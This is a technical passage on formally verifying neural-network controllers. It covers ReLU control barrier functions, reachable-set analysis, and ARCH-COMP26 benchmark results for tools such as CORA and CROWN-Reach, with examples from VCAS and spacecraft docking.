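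The analyst has to show that the set lies within the safe limits and that the vehicle cannot cross its boundary, where b = 0. For a smooth barrier and continuous motion, the second condition is that b must not be falling at any boundary point. A ReLU barrier is linear in each activation region, b(x) = w·x + c. If the vehicle's velocity is f(x), the condition within a region is

w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point.

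A barrier proof only has to check the regions that touch the boundary. For the steering network with continuously updated commands and the barrier b(e) = 4 − |e|, that means checking two points, e = 4 and e = −4. The vehicle moves inwards at speed 6 at both points, so the network is safe.

The kinks where regions meet need care. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with two state variables, where an engineer can choose any control input u:

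ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂.

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The barrier is b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, so the set is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin. On each of its four straight sides, some u keeps the vehicle inside. At the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the side to the right of the corner requires u ≤ −5 and the side to the left requires u ≥ 5, so no input satisfies both. The vehicle is moving upwards at speed 5 whatever u is, so it leaves the set through the corner.

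An analyst who checked only the interiors of the regions would have approved this barrier. Zhang and colleagues therefore also check the places where regions meet. At each one, some input must take the vehicle into a neighbouring region without lowering b there. To find the relevant regions, they cover the state space with small boxes and discard those whose computed output range excludes zero. *SEEV* (2024) instead starts from one activation set and enumerates others from there, then checks the regions before the "hinges" between them.

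Listing all the combinations of regions that meet takes the most computation. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that the work can grow exponentially with the number of regions on the boundary. They prove that the list is unnecessary if the vehicle's velocity is a fixed function of its state. In that case, the set is invariant if and only if w·f(x) ≥ 0 at the boundary points of each region whose piece of boundary is more than an isolated corner or edge.

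The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a suitable input exists, and that input can differ on the two sides of a kink. Ren and colleagues assume that f already includes the controller. The controller gives only one input at the corner of the diamond, and that input fails the test on at least one side.

Their algorithm finds one region on the boundary and moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the whole boundary. It can also refute a barrier, which they describe as a first for ReLU barriers. Earlier methods often used stricter conditions than necessary, so a barrier that failed the check could still be valid.

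A continuous-time proof still has to match how the controller runs. The barrier 4 − |e| is valid for the steering network if the network updates the command continuously. If the vehicle holds each command for two seconds, it crosses the line at full speed and violates the same barrier on the other side.

### Following all possible trips at once

Most closed-loop tools don't use an invariant set. They start with all possible initial states, compute every state the vehicle could be in a moment later, and repeat this up to a time limit. If these reachable sets contain no unsafe states, the vehicle is safe up to that limit. Unlike a proof with VerSAILLE, the result does not cover longer trips.

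The tools usually compute sets that are slightly too large. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that this excess compounds, because a loose limit on one output loosens the limit on the next input. The steering network with one-second commands shows how quickly the excess can grow. If the offset is between 2 and 3, the command is between −4 and −2. Simply adding the two ranges gives offsets from −2 to 1, although the true offsets run from −1 to 0. The same method gives −2 to 3 after the second step and −6 to 5 after the third. The calculation can then no longer rule out a violation, even though the real vehicle has not moved since its first command. Better tools track how the command depends on the offset, or divide the initial states into small pieces.

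The annual ARCH-COMP event compares such tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and twelve benchmark systems, some with several variants:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 1 | 0 |

One further immrax result is unclear, because the report's summary lists it as refuted but its text lists it as verified. One of CORA's proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers a smaller set of initial states.

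The benchmark closest to ACAS Xu is a version of VCAS, the vertical collision-avoidance system from earlier sections, with nine small networks. They issue a new advisory every second, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. The aircraft must not come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of an intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on every case:

| Initial descent rate (feet per second) | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the worst acceleration |
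|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

In the second row, both cases have the same networks and the same initial encounter. The pilot's response determines whether the aircraft come too close, so a proof about the networks alone could not distinguish the two cases.

Timing can also change the result. In the benchmarks, a controller normally holds each command until its next update, but immrax models the command as changing continuously. With continuous commands, immrax found a violation for a single pendulum, while the other three tools proved the pendulum safe with held commands.

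How engineers train a controller also affects how easy it is to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the standard way, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single points.

A spacecraft-docking benchmark remains unsolved. Its equations of motion are linear, and its controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear safety rule, which limits speed according to distance. Simulated trajectories look stable, but CORA's reachable sets grow uncontrollably. JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of initial velocities was halved.

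Sasaki and colleagues found that essentially the same problems were solved as in 2025, although JuliaReach was considerably faster on several. None of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. TaxiNet has 216,000 inputs, and its equations of motion would have to include what the camera sees from each position. Closed-loop analysis of such a network still means replacing the camera with something simpler, whether a table of error rates, a generator of artificial images or a worst-case assumption about the network's estimates.
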